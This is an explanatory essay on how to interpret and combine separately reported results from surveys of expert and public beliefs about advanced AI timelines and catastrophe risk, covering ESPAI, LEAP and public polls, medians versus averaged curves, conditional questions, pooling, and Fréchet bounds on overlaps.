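# Estimating beliefs about advanced AI risk from surveys that report each question separately

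## What surveys of AI risk ask, and what they publish

Survey organisers ask people when they expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to arrive, how likely they think it is to end in catastrophe, and how fast they would like it to develop. Some survey AI researchers, while others survey experienced forecasters or the general public. They mostly publish one result per question, such as a median date, a median probability or the share of people who want slower progress. Journalists and officials then quote these results as evidence of what each group believes.

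Reporting each question separately causes trouble when someone needs an answer that spans two questions. Suppose an official reads that AI researchers, taken together, give a 50% chance that machines will outdo people at every task by the early 2040s. She also reads that about half of the researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. She wants to know how many of them think the technology is both near and dangerous, because she expects those people to be the most likely to support action now. She can't calculate that number exactly from the two results. An example with invented figures shows why.

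### Marginal, joint and conditional results

A hypothetical survey asks 100 researchers whether human-level AI will arrive by 2045 or later, and whether it is dangerous. In one version, the answers are as follows.

| Invented survey A | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2045 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Later | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The totals along the edges are the marginal distributions, a name that comes from their place in the table's margins. A marginal result covers one question and ignores the other: 60 researchers say "by 2045", and 50 say "dangerous". The four inner cells form the joint distribution, which is how often each combination of answers occurs in the same people. A conditional distribution covers the answers to one question among only those people who gave a particular answer to the other. Of the 60 researchers who say "by 2045", 40 also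 say "dangerous", so the conditional share is 67%. In general:

share of group N that also belongs to D = (share in both N and D) ÷ (share in N)

Of the 50 researchers who say "dangerous", 40 (80%) also say "by 2045". This is different from the share of those who say "by 2045" who also say "dangerous", which divides the same 40 people by the size of a different group.

Now keep every total and change the cells.

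| Invented survey B | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2045 | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Later | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

In survey A, 67% of researchers who expect AI early call it dangerous, compared with 25% of those who expect it late. In survey B the relation is reversed, with 25% of the early group and 88% of the late group calling it dangerous, and only 15 researchers think AI is both near and dangerous. If the organisers published only the totals for each question, a reader could not tell the two surveys apart.

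Adding up the cells of a joint distribution gives the marginal distributions, but recovering the joint distribution from the marginals takes extra information. In a two-by-two table with known totals, one cell is enough to work out the other three. Survey organisers sometimes publish a conditional share from which that cell can be calculated. For example, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reports that 68% thought good outcomes from highly capable AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. So about 33% of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48) were net optimists who also gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

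The rest of the table can be calculated from one more total. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 57.8% of all participants gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Subtracting the 33% who were also net optimists leaves about 25% who gave that chance but were not net optimists, or some 79% of all non-optimists. This assumes that both published shares cover the same respondents, which is fair here because 2,704 of the 2,778 answered the question.

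### Two kinds of percentage

The invented researchers either called AI dangerous or did not. Respondents to real expert surveys usually give a number, so the results can contain two kinds of percentage. One is the share of respondents who hold some view, and the other is a subjective probability, the chance that one respondent gives to an event. In "Half of researchers say at least 5%", the half is a share of respondents and the 5% is a subjective probability. The sentence can be true even if no researcher thinks the chance is 50% or exactly 5%.

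The median is the middle respondent's answer when all the answers are put in order, so a median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents gave 5% or more and at least half gave 5% or less. Newspapers tend to report the figure without saying that it divides the respondents in half. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines about the 2023 survey as variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5 percent chance AI could wipe out humanity. A reader of those headlines would think that researchers agree on 5%. For the general version of its extinction question, AI Impacts reported a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is so far above the median because a minority of respondents gave much higher numbers.

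Even careful summaries of survey results can be wrong or easy to misread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey put the chance at 81% that AI will have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems (famous unsolved problems in mathematics) by 2040. Those experts actually gave a chance of 81% or more, and some of them may have been close to certain. Sandkühler and colleagues write more precisely that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But someone who skims that sentence can still mistake 38–51% for the chance of extinction.

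The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects that subjective probabilities of AI risk, unlike most forecasts policymakers see, do not come from a validated model or method. This is a strong objection to reading a median of 5% as a measurement of the danger, but a much weaker one to reading it as a measurement of what researchers believe, which is what a survey could measure directly.

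### The main surveys

The 2023 survey belongs to a series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace (2025), who leads the survey, explains in *FAQ* that AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach from leading AI conferences and journals. It drew on two of these venues at first and has drawn on six since 2023. To fit in more questions, it sends most of them to a random 5–50% of respondents, and it gives each respondent one of three wordings of the extinction question. This limits how many people answer any given pair of questions. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the main question on dates and 675 answered one on the pace of progress they would prefer. If chance alone decided who got which, only about 400 people answered both. Their answers can be found in the anonymised 2023 data, which AI Impacts has released. In December 2024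 AI Impacts added a reanalysis with open-source code.

ESPAI defines two milestones for advanced AI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts the machines. ESPAI asks some respondents about HLMI and others about FAOL.

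The headline date for each milestone takes some explaining. In the 2023 wave AI Impacts obtained three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs, and averaged the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the chance that respondent i gives to HLMI by year t, the average over n respondents is

F̄(t) = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(t)

and the "50% date" is the year in which F̄(t) reaches 0.5. This is an average of subjective probabilities, and it does not fix the share of researchers who expect HLMI by that year. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a third of researchers give HLMI a 90% chance by the date in question and two thirds give it 30%. The average is 50%, and only a third of them think it more likely than not. If two thirds give 70% and a third give 10%, the average is again 50%, and now two thirds think it more likely than not. The official who wants to know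 how many researchers think HLMI "near" therefore lacks even the marginal share. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls the 2023 date a median estimate, which is a different quantity.

A single year also doesn't show how wide the forecasts are. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* advises against reducing them to the year when the probability reaches 50%. It suggests giving two probabilities with their years, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 that all tasks or occupations can be automated.

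AI Impacts fielded the latest wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The main results here come second-hand from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The 50% date for HLMI was 2042, compared with 2047 in the wave a year earlier and 2061 in the first wave. The 50% date for FAOL was 2098. According to Portfolio, the researchers do not know why the two dates are 56 years apart, though differences in definition and wording may explain part of the gap.

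On the general question about extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. With the three wordings pooled, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania cites quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% from a December 2024 survey, apparently this one, so a quarter of the researchers put the chance at 1% or lower.

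The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute asks the same panel new questions every month and publishes reports on each wave with each group's forecasts. Because the panel is stable, it can compare one person's answers over time. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes 264 experts and superforecasters who had completed both the first wave and the eighth, held in April and May 2026.

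In that eighth wave, the median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, more than 50% of LEAP panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means roughly a system that outperforms the best professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The 80% is a subjective probability, while the 50% is a share of people, used as the threshold that defines the forecast event and not as a measure of present opinion. The panel's median date of 2050 is conditional on this event happening before 2100. This condition limits the futures a forecaster has to consider, whereas the conditions in the two-by-two tables limited the group of people.

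LEAP also covers catastrophe. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article describes the event as the death of at least 10% of the world's population.

The same institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022, a single event in which experts and superforecasters estimated risks to humanity. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports the tournament's estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI this century as near 3%, but does not specify which group the figure comes from.

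Public polls are larger, but they usually offer a scale of words, so the published percentages are shares of respondents, not subjective probabilities. In October 2025 YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would pass beyond human control. Politico polled 12,407 adults in six countries in mid-September 2026. A Russian news summary, 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, reports that 17% of the Americans chose "almost certain" for the destruction of humanity by AI, which is easy to misread as a 17% chance. It reports that another 20% chose a significant risk, 26% a moderate one, 15% a very small one and 7% none.

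### Four things people try to work out

Readers who combine results like these usually want one of four estimates. One is the overlap between two views, or the share of people who hold both, which is what the official at the start wanted. Others look for this overlap in the 2024 ESPAI results on risk and pace. In that wave, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar outcome, and 34% said a slower pace of progress would make them most optimistic. Based on these totals alone, the share of researchers in both groups could be anywhere from 0% to 34%. These limits on the overlap are known as Fréchet bounds.

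A reader may instead want one overall probability of disaster and try to build it from answers about separate risks or steps. A study by the research group MIT FutureTech asked 272 experts about 24 categories of AI risk, and they judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm if current trends continue. Adding those 18 probabilities gives more than 180%, which cannot be a probability. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warn against any single total because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

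Marginal results don't show whether two views are associated, for instance whether people who expect HLMI sooner also think it more dangerous. Surveys A and B had identical totals but opposite associations. Grace also reports results by subgroup, in which respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI earlier, in aggregate, and gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. This is weak evidence about individuals, because the people within each region who expected HLMI earliest could still be the least worried.

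The last estimate is a difference between groups, most often between experts and the public. It needs only one marginal result from each group, but the two results have to be of the same kind. The 53% of Americans in the YouGov poll can't be compared with the 10% median in ESPAI, because the first figure is a share of people and the second is a probability. Even when the results are of the same kind, surveys can disagree about the size of the difference. Portfolio cites a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center in which 56% of AI experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the same period and found shares of 57.5% among experts and 42.0% among the public. The expert shares are nearly the same in both surveys, but the gap between experts and the public is 39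 points in the first and 15.5 in the second.

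## Checking whether two published results can be combined

As the Pew and LEAP figures show, two results of the same kind can still differ in other ways that matter. Before combining or comparing them, a reader should check whether they match on who answered, when they answered, the event they had in mind, its deadline, any condition attached to it, the kind of quantity reported, and the summary statistic. A mismatch doesn't always rule out the comparison, because the reader can sometimes correct for the difference or show that it is small.

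### The seven checks

The first check is whether the two results describe the same population. If they don't, they can't be combined to estimate how many researchers both fear extinction and want slower progress. ESPAI passes this check even when different respondents answer the two questions, because AI Impacts assigns the questions at random. Two different surveys of "AI experts" may not pass. ESPAI's experts have all written AI papers, whereas LEAP's include 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, so a difference between the surveys' results could come from the mix of professions. However, LEAP's data suggest that profession matters little. Of 408 comparisons between its expert groups in the first three waves, 32 were statistically significant, and about 20 would be expected by chance.

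The survey date matters because opinion can move fast. Sandkühler and colleagues report that ESPAI's 50% date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023. Someone who pairs a 2022 result on timing with a 2023 result on risk describes a group that never held both views at once. News can also arrive in the middle of a wave. The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP's eighth wave on 20 April 2026 with a question about a benchmark run by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. METR added a much-discussed new model to that benchmark on 8 May, near the end of the wave, when some panellists may already have answered.

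Events with similar names can differ in content. A disaster that killed a fifth of humanity would count as an AI catastrophe in LEAP but not in ESPAI's extinction question, and a permanent loss of control that killed no one would count only in ESPAI's. Since neither event contains the other, either could be more probable. HLMI and FAOL sound nearly identical, but in 2023 the forecast dates for a 50% chance of each were 69 years apart.

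The same two questions have different time horizons. LEAP's experts gave catastrophe a 2% chance by 2050, while ESPAI's general extinction question has no deadline. If the yearly risk stayed constant from 2026 on, 2% by 2050 would grow to about 8% over a century, so the deadline alone could explain much of the gap between LEAP's 2% and ESPAI's 10%. Neither survey tests the assumption of a constant rate.

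Conditions are easy to lose when someone quotes a result. For one of its questions on outcomes, AI Impacts told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. For a single respondent, the conversion to an unconditional probability is:

P(HLMI and a bad outcome) = P(HLMI) × P(bad outcome, if HLMI exists)

If a respondent gives HLMI a 60% chance of being built and a bad outcome a 10% chance if it is built (invented numbers), her unconditional probability of a bad outcome from HLMI is 6%. ESPAI's HLMI dates are also conditional, because respondents had to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. Someone who expects a world war in the 2030s could give an early date and still doubt that HLMI will arrive by then.

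A share of respondents and a subjective probability are different kinds of quantity, and LEAP has added a third, a forecast of how many people will give a certain answer. Finally, the two results should use the same summary statistic. The mean answer to ESPAI's general extinction question in 2023 was about three times the median, so comparing one survey's mean with another's median could show a threefold difference between two groups with identical opinions.

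### LEAP's 23% for rapid progress

In LEAP's first wave, the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of that scenario.

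Critics objected in November 2025 that the experts had predicted a vote share rather than stated a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may give that candidate a 90% chance of winning. Similarly, a panellist who expects 30% of colleagues to choose "slow" should answer 30% however confident she is in that figure.

Some algebra shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Let r be the probability that a forecaster gives to rapid progress. She expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share b to choose it anyway if it doesn't. Then:

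expected share = r × a + (1 − r) × b

If r is 23%, a is 90% and b is 20%, the expected share is 36%. The probability inferred from an answer of 23% depends heavily on what she thinks of the panel.

| Invented: share choosing "rapid" if it happens (a) | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't (b) | Probability of rapid progress (r) behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
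| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the forecaster whose expected share is 36% does best by answering 36%. Under absolute error, she would do best by answering 20%, the share she expects without rapid progress, because she thinks rapid progress is unlikely.

The institute's researchers defended the design, saying that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true and that a panel vote gives the institute something to score forecasts against. They also trust the panel's collective judgement more than any one member's. A panellist who would call any outcome rapid can still usefully forecast what the others will say. The researchers thought the damage was small because several pieces of evidence supported each main finding of the report. They accepted that the text needed changing, and by early December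 2025 it stated that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

That wording now matches the question, but it doesn't show which question the respondents thought they were answering. The question ran to more than three pages with its scenarios, and at least one respondent said afterwards that he had misread it. The 23% may therefore be an average of some answers that were vote shares and others that were probabilities, which makes it unsuitable for any calculation that needs the probability of rapid progress. The institute had a good reason to ask about the panel's vote, because it wanted to score the forecasts, but it could have asked for the probability as well.

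The "slow" scenario also covers a wider range of outcomes than its description. In that description, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Panellists who expected less than that had no lower option, so the average expert's 28% for "slow" covers anything from substantial progress to none.

### The survey at a Harvard event

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience of a public lecture at Harvard ESPAI's general extinction question. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the talk, which drew on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, moderated the discussion. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their answers before the talk were already far higher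 than the AI researchers' answers.

| | ESPAI 2023 | Harvard audience, before the talk |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,321 authors of AI papers | 89 people at the lecture |
| Date | October 2023 | March 2026 |
| Event | Extinction or similar disempowerment | The same |
| Deadline | None | None |
| Condition | None | AI companies proceed largely unimpeded |
| Form of answer | Any number | One of seven ranges |
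| Median | 5% | In the 40–60% range |
| Mean | 16.2% | 50.5% |

Kestin and Soares attribute the difference to self-selection, the different populations, the added condition, the ranges, and the more than two years between the surveys. They don't estimate how much each factor contributed, but a reader can put rough limits on some of the contributions.

Time probably explains only a little of the difference. ESPAI's own median on this question had reached only 10% by December 2024, though it wasn't measured in the fifteen months between then and the lecture. Rounding to ranges can't explain much either. A person who would have written 5% belongs in the "5–20%" range, which is far below 40%. Kestin and Soares calculated the mean by giving each person the midpoint of the chosen range, and since no range is wider than 20 points, this can shift the mean by at most 10 points. But people with no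 firm view may have defaulted to the middle of the seven options, which was 40–60% and labelled "roughly a coin flip".

The condition could matter more. Suppose a respondent gives a 50% chance that companies will proceed unimpeded, a 40% chance of extinction if they do, and a 5% chance if governments step in (invented numbers). She would answer 40% to the Harvard question and 22.5% to the ESPAI question without changing her mind. The share of the actual difference this explains depends on how likely the audience thought intervention was, which the survey didn't measure.

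The remaining possible explanation is self-selection, since the attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Prior familiarity with the subject doesn't seem to have made them worried, because well-read attendees and newcomers gave similar estimates before the talk. Whatever the explanation, the difference between 5% and 50% doesn't measure the gap between AI researchers and the educated public.

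The before-and-after comparison is more reliable, because the same 89 people answered the same question twice in one evening. Their mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their answer, 6 lowering it and 54 keeping it the same. But Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some of the audience may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

### How ESPAI arrives at its 50% dates

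ESPAI's 2047 date for HLMI comes from averaged curves based on two versions of the question. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person supplied three points on a curve that rises from 0% towards 100%.

AI Impacts then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a family of curves often used for waiting times, and two numbers fix its form, a shape k and a scale θ. For each respondent, AI Impacts chose the k and θ that minimise

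Σ (pⱼ − F(tⱼ; k, θ))²

where pⱼ is the probability that the respondent attached to time tⱼ, and F is the fitted probability at that time. Two adjustable numbers can't generally match three points. In its reanalysis of the survey, AI Impacts shows a respondent who gave 90% within 150 years and whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. Yet when it replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, the aggregate barely changed.

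The averaging has a larger effect. The year in which the mean probability reaches 50% can differ from the median respondent's date, as an example with three invented respondents shows.

| Invented: probability of HLMI by | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| Ben | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Chloe | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Mean | 23% | 47% | 53% |
| Median | 20% | 50% | 60% |

Ana's 50% date is 2030, Ben's is 2040 and Chloe's is after 2050, so the median date is 2040. The mean probability doesn't reach 50% until the mid-2040s, because Chloe's lower probabilities reduce it.

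Averaging the years directly would be much worse. Among respondents who saw fixed probabilities, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310 years because a few people gave enormous numbers. Probabilities must be between 0% and 100%, which limits how far any one person can move the mean probability.

The raw answers show what the median respondent said in each half of the sample.

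| Time until a 50% chance of HLMI, 2023 wave | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| From averaged curves | 17 years (2040) | 34 years (2057) |
| From the median raw answer | 20 years (2043) | 40 years (2063) |

AI Impacts gives the two halves equal weight, and the combined curve reaches 50% after 24 years, in 2047. So the median respondent did not give that date under either wording.

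This matters when someone compares ESPAI with surveys that do report medians. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the median respondent in their 2012–13 survey expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050. Comparing that result with ESPAI's 2047 can't show that expert opinion stayed the same for a decade, because the surveys used different statistics and different groups of experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes that conclusion easy to draw, because it lists the two surveys together and calls 2047 a median.

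Comparisons between ESPAI waves are safer, as long as the dates come from the same analysis. AI Impacts first published the 2022 date as 2059, then recalculated it as 2060 after small changes to its code and data cleaning. The reanalysis uses a median curve instead of the mean, but its author chose it for convenience and has very low confidence that it is an improvement. The two statistics measure different things, and readers who want the median researcher's date can get it from the released data.

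### Comparing experts with the public

When two surveys have no respondents in common, a reader can't ask how many people hold both an expert's view and a layperson's view, because nobody belongs to both samples. Only the difference between the two groups' results is left to estimate. With independent random samples, the standard error of a difference between two shares is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

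where p₁ and p₂ are the shares and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of respondents. If about 300 experts and 1,400 members of the public answered LEAP's question about AI's effect on the United States, the 15.5-point gap between them has a margin of about 6 points either way. Weighting the answers would widen that margin somewhat.

That margin is far too small to explain Pew's gap of 39 points. The expert shares nearly agree, so almost all of the disagreement is about the public, of whom 42% are positive in LEAP and 17% in Pew's survey. Chance can't plausibly explain so large a difference between polls of this kind, and a rapid change in public opinion is unlikely to explain it either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Those figures come from a different question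 put to a different population, but they suggest that such opinions change slowly.

How the institute recruited its public panel is a more plausible explanation for the difference. The panel consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier research, and the institute reweights their answers to match the US population. Reweighting can correct for characteristics such as age or education, but engaged volunteers may be more hopeful about technology than other people of the same age and education. The answer options could also matter, because some people who would otherwise choose "positive" will choose "equally positive and negative" if a poll offers it. Pew's larger figure is probably the better estimate of the gap between experts and Americans in general, though neither survey is conclusive.

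LEAP is more useful for forecasts, because experts and the public answer the same question in the same wave. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median date was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The groups' forecasts for the end of 2026 were much closer. Experts expected AI to manage 3.4-hour tasks at that success rate by then, while superforecasters said 3.5 hours and the public said 3.

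Answers vary widely within each group, so a seven-year difference between medians doesn't mean that a typical expert and a typical layperson disagree by seven years. To compare individuals, an analyst can calculate how often a randomly chosen expert predicts faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. This requires only the full distribution of each group's answers, because the analyst draws the two people separately. For LEAP's first three waves, the institute reported that the expert was 16% more likely than chance to predict faster progress. That means about 58% of pairs if the 16% is relative to an even chance, or 66% if it is in percentage points. The two groups' answers overlap a great deal in either case.

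None of these differences shows that expertise causes optimism. Experts may also be richer, younger or more often male than the public, and separating those influences requires microdata.

### When to pool several surveys

Pooling treats several samples as one larger sample. It works when the samples come from the same population at about the same time and the respondents understood the question in the same way. Sandkühler and colleagues checked this for two versions of a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research, one of which included an extra example about bias in AI models. The average answers differed by 0.03 standard deviations (p = 0.56), so they combined the two groups into one sample of 1,329. A high p-value alone doesn't justify pooling, because a real difference can go undetected in a small sample. Here, if the two groups were about equal in size, the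 95% margin of error on the difference is about 0.11 standard deviations either way, which rules out any large effect of the extra example.

They made a similar check when ESPAI grew from two publication venues to six. Respondents from the original two venues held opinions very similar to those of the full sample, so the change is unlikely to distort comparisons with earlier waves.

Two survey waves that can be compared shouldn't necessarily be pooled. In 2022, 48% of 559 respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, compared with 38% of 2,704 in 2023. The 10-point drop is more than four times its standard error of 2.3 points. Pooling the waves would hide this drop, which is the useful finding, and give a figure of about 40%, close to the 2023 result only because that wave was nearly five times larger.

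Differences in wording call for more judgement. AI Impacts combines its fixed-probability and fixed-year answers, which lead to dates 17 years apart, because it doesn't know which wording is more accurate. Equal weights are reasonable in that case, and a single date is easier to use than two. But the combined date of 2047 depends on the weights, so anyone who quotes it should also give the range due to wording alone, 2040 to 2057.

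Results can differ too much to average even when the question wording is identical. Kestin and Soares asked their audience whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 93% agreed before the talk. In a 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement, and in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did. The average is 68%, which describes none of the three groups. Pew and LEAP are a harder case because both aim to describe the American public. An average of their figures, 17% and 42%, would look more precise than either survey is, so it is better to report both figures and explain how each organisation found its respondents.

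## Finding the range of overlap that separate results allow

If two results describe the same people at the same time, their totals limit how many people can hold both views. In each of the invented surveys A and B, 60 of 100 researchers expected human-level AI by 2045 and 50 called it dangerous. The overlap was 40 people in A and 15 in B. With these totals, it could have been anywhere from 10 to 50. Calculating these limits, called the Fréchet bounds, takes only addition and subtraction.

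### Two views

Let p be the share of people who hold one view, q the share who hold the other, and x the share who hold both. Then p − x hold only the first view, q − x hold only the second, and 1 − p − q + x hold neither.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2045 | x | p − x | p |
| Later | q − x | 1 − p − q + x | 1 − p |
| Total | q | 1 − q | 1 |

No cell can contain a negative number of people. The cells p − x and q − x therefore keep x from exceeding either p or q, and the bottom-right cell keeps it from falling below p + q − 1. Since x itself can't be negative either:

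max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ x ≤ min(p, q)

The lower limit on the overlap is above zero only when the two shares add up to more than 100%, because two groups that large in one population must share members.

Both limits can occur, as can everything between them.

| Invented: 60 say "by 2045", 50 say "dangerous" | Both | Only "by 2045" | Only "dangerous" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest overlap | 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
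| Survey B | 15 | 45 | 35 | 5 |
| Survey A | 40 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Largest overlap | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 |

The overlap increases by one if someone who only says "by 2045" and someone who only says "dangerous" exchange their answers about danger. One of them now holds both views and the other holds neither, but the total for each answer stays the same. Repeating the exchange produces every overlap from 10 to 50.

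The distance between the limits always equals the smallest of the table's four totals (p, q, 1 − p and 1 − q), which here is 40 points, so the range is narrow only if almost everyone or almost nobody holds one of the views. The range also always includes p × q, the overlap that would occur if the two answers were unrelated, which is why surveys A and B could have the same totals but opposite associations.

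Sometimes we can work out the exact overlap between two answers even though the totals alone allow a range. In ESPAI's 2023 wave, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance and 38% gave them at least a 10% chance. The totals allow an overlap of 0% to 38%, but it must be 38% because everyone who gave at least 10% also gave at least 5%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that in the same wave, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic and 38% said faster progress would. These totals allow an overlap of 0% to 35%, but it is 0% because each person could choose only one speed.

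The other three cells of the table also have limits, which can be more useful than those on the overlap. In the 2024 wave, 51% of researchers gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance, but 34% chose slower progress. So at least 17% gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance and did not choose slower progress. An official who assumes that worried researchers want a slowdown would be wrong about roughly a third of them or more.

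### Two medians

Medians are less useful for this purpose. Suppose a reader has the median date for HLMI and the median probability of extinction, and wants to know how many researchers are in both the earlier half on dates and the higher half on risk. Each half contains 50% of the researchers, so the overlap could be anywhere from 0%, if everyone who expects HLMI early is less worried than the median researcher, to 50%, if the early half and the worried half are the same people. The range would be the same if the median probability were 1% or 60%, because medians don't show which researchers are on either side.

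Real answers don't split exactly in half at the median, because people like round numbers. The median for extremely bad outcomes in 2023 was 5%, so at least half of the respondents gave 5% or less. Since 57.8% gave 5% or more, at least 7.8% must have answered exactly 5%. A published share of people at or above some probability is therefore a better starting point than a median.

### Three or more views

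For k views held by shares p₁ to pₖ, the limits on the share of people who hold all of them are:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ share holding all k ≤ smallest of the shares

Anyone who doesn't hold all k views lacks at least one of them. The share of people who lack at least one can't exceed the sum of the shares who lack each, so 1 minus that sum is the lower limit on the share who hold all k. Tabri (2026), in *Sharp Fréchet-Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation*, credits these limits to Hoeffding (1940) and Fréchet (1951).

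The 2023 wave of ESPAI is a real example, in which AI Impacts asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The table covers the five scenarios that most often drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern, adding them one at a time.

| Scenario added | Share concerned | Share concerned about this and all those above |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of false information | 86% | 86% |
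| Manipulation of public opinion | 79% | 65–79% |
| Dangerous groups making powerful tools | 73% | 38–73% |
| Authoritarian control of populations | 73% | 11–73% |
| Worsening economic inequality | 71% | 0–71% |

Although more than 70% of researchers are concerned about each of the five scenarios, it is possible that none of them is concerned about all five. But at least 41% must be concerned about four or more, however their answers combine. The five shares add up to 382%, so the average researcher is concerned about 3.82 scenarios. The share concerned about four or more is smallest if some researchers are concerned about all five and everyone else is concerned about exactly three. If s is the share concerned about all five, then 5s + 3(1 − s) = 3.82, which gives s = 41%.

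### A case where the overlap is known

Readers can test the bounds on the net optimists of 2023, who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, because Grace and colleagues published enough to work out how many of them also gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The optimists were 68.3% of respondents, and 57.8% of all respondents gave disaster that chance. From these totals:

- smallest overlap: 68.3% + 57.8% − 100% = 26.1%
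- largest overlap: 57.8%

The actual overlap was 33.1% of all respondents, or 48.4% of the optimists. This is about a fifth of the way up the range. A guess at the midpoint, 42% of all respondents, would have been 9 points too high.

The overlap is near the low end of the possible range because optimists were less likely than other respondents to give disaster a 5% chance. The question's format probably contributed to this, since respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and any probability they gave to disaster left less for the other four.

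Dividing the limits by 68.3% shows that the share of net optimists who gave disaster at least a 5% chance must be between 38% and 85%. Grace and colleagues present the actual figure, nearly half, as a sign of how uncertain even the optimists are. The finding is still informative, but a reader who already knew the totals should be less surprised by it, because the totals alone guarantee a share of at least 38%.

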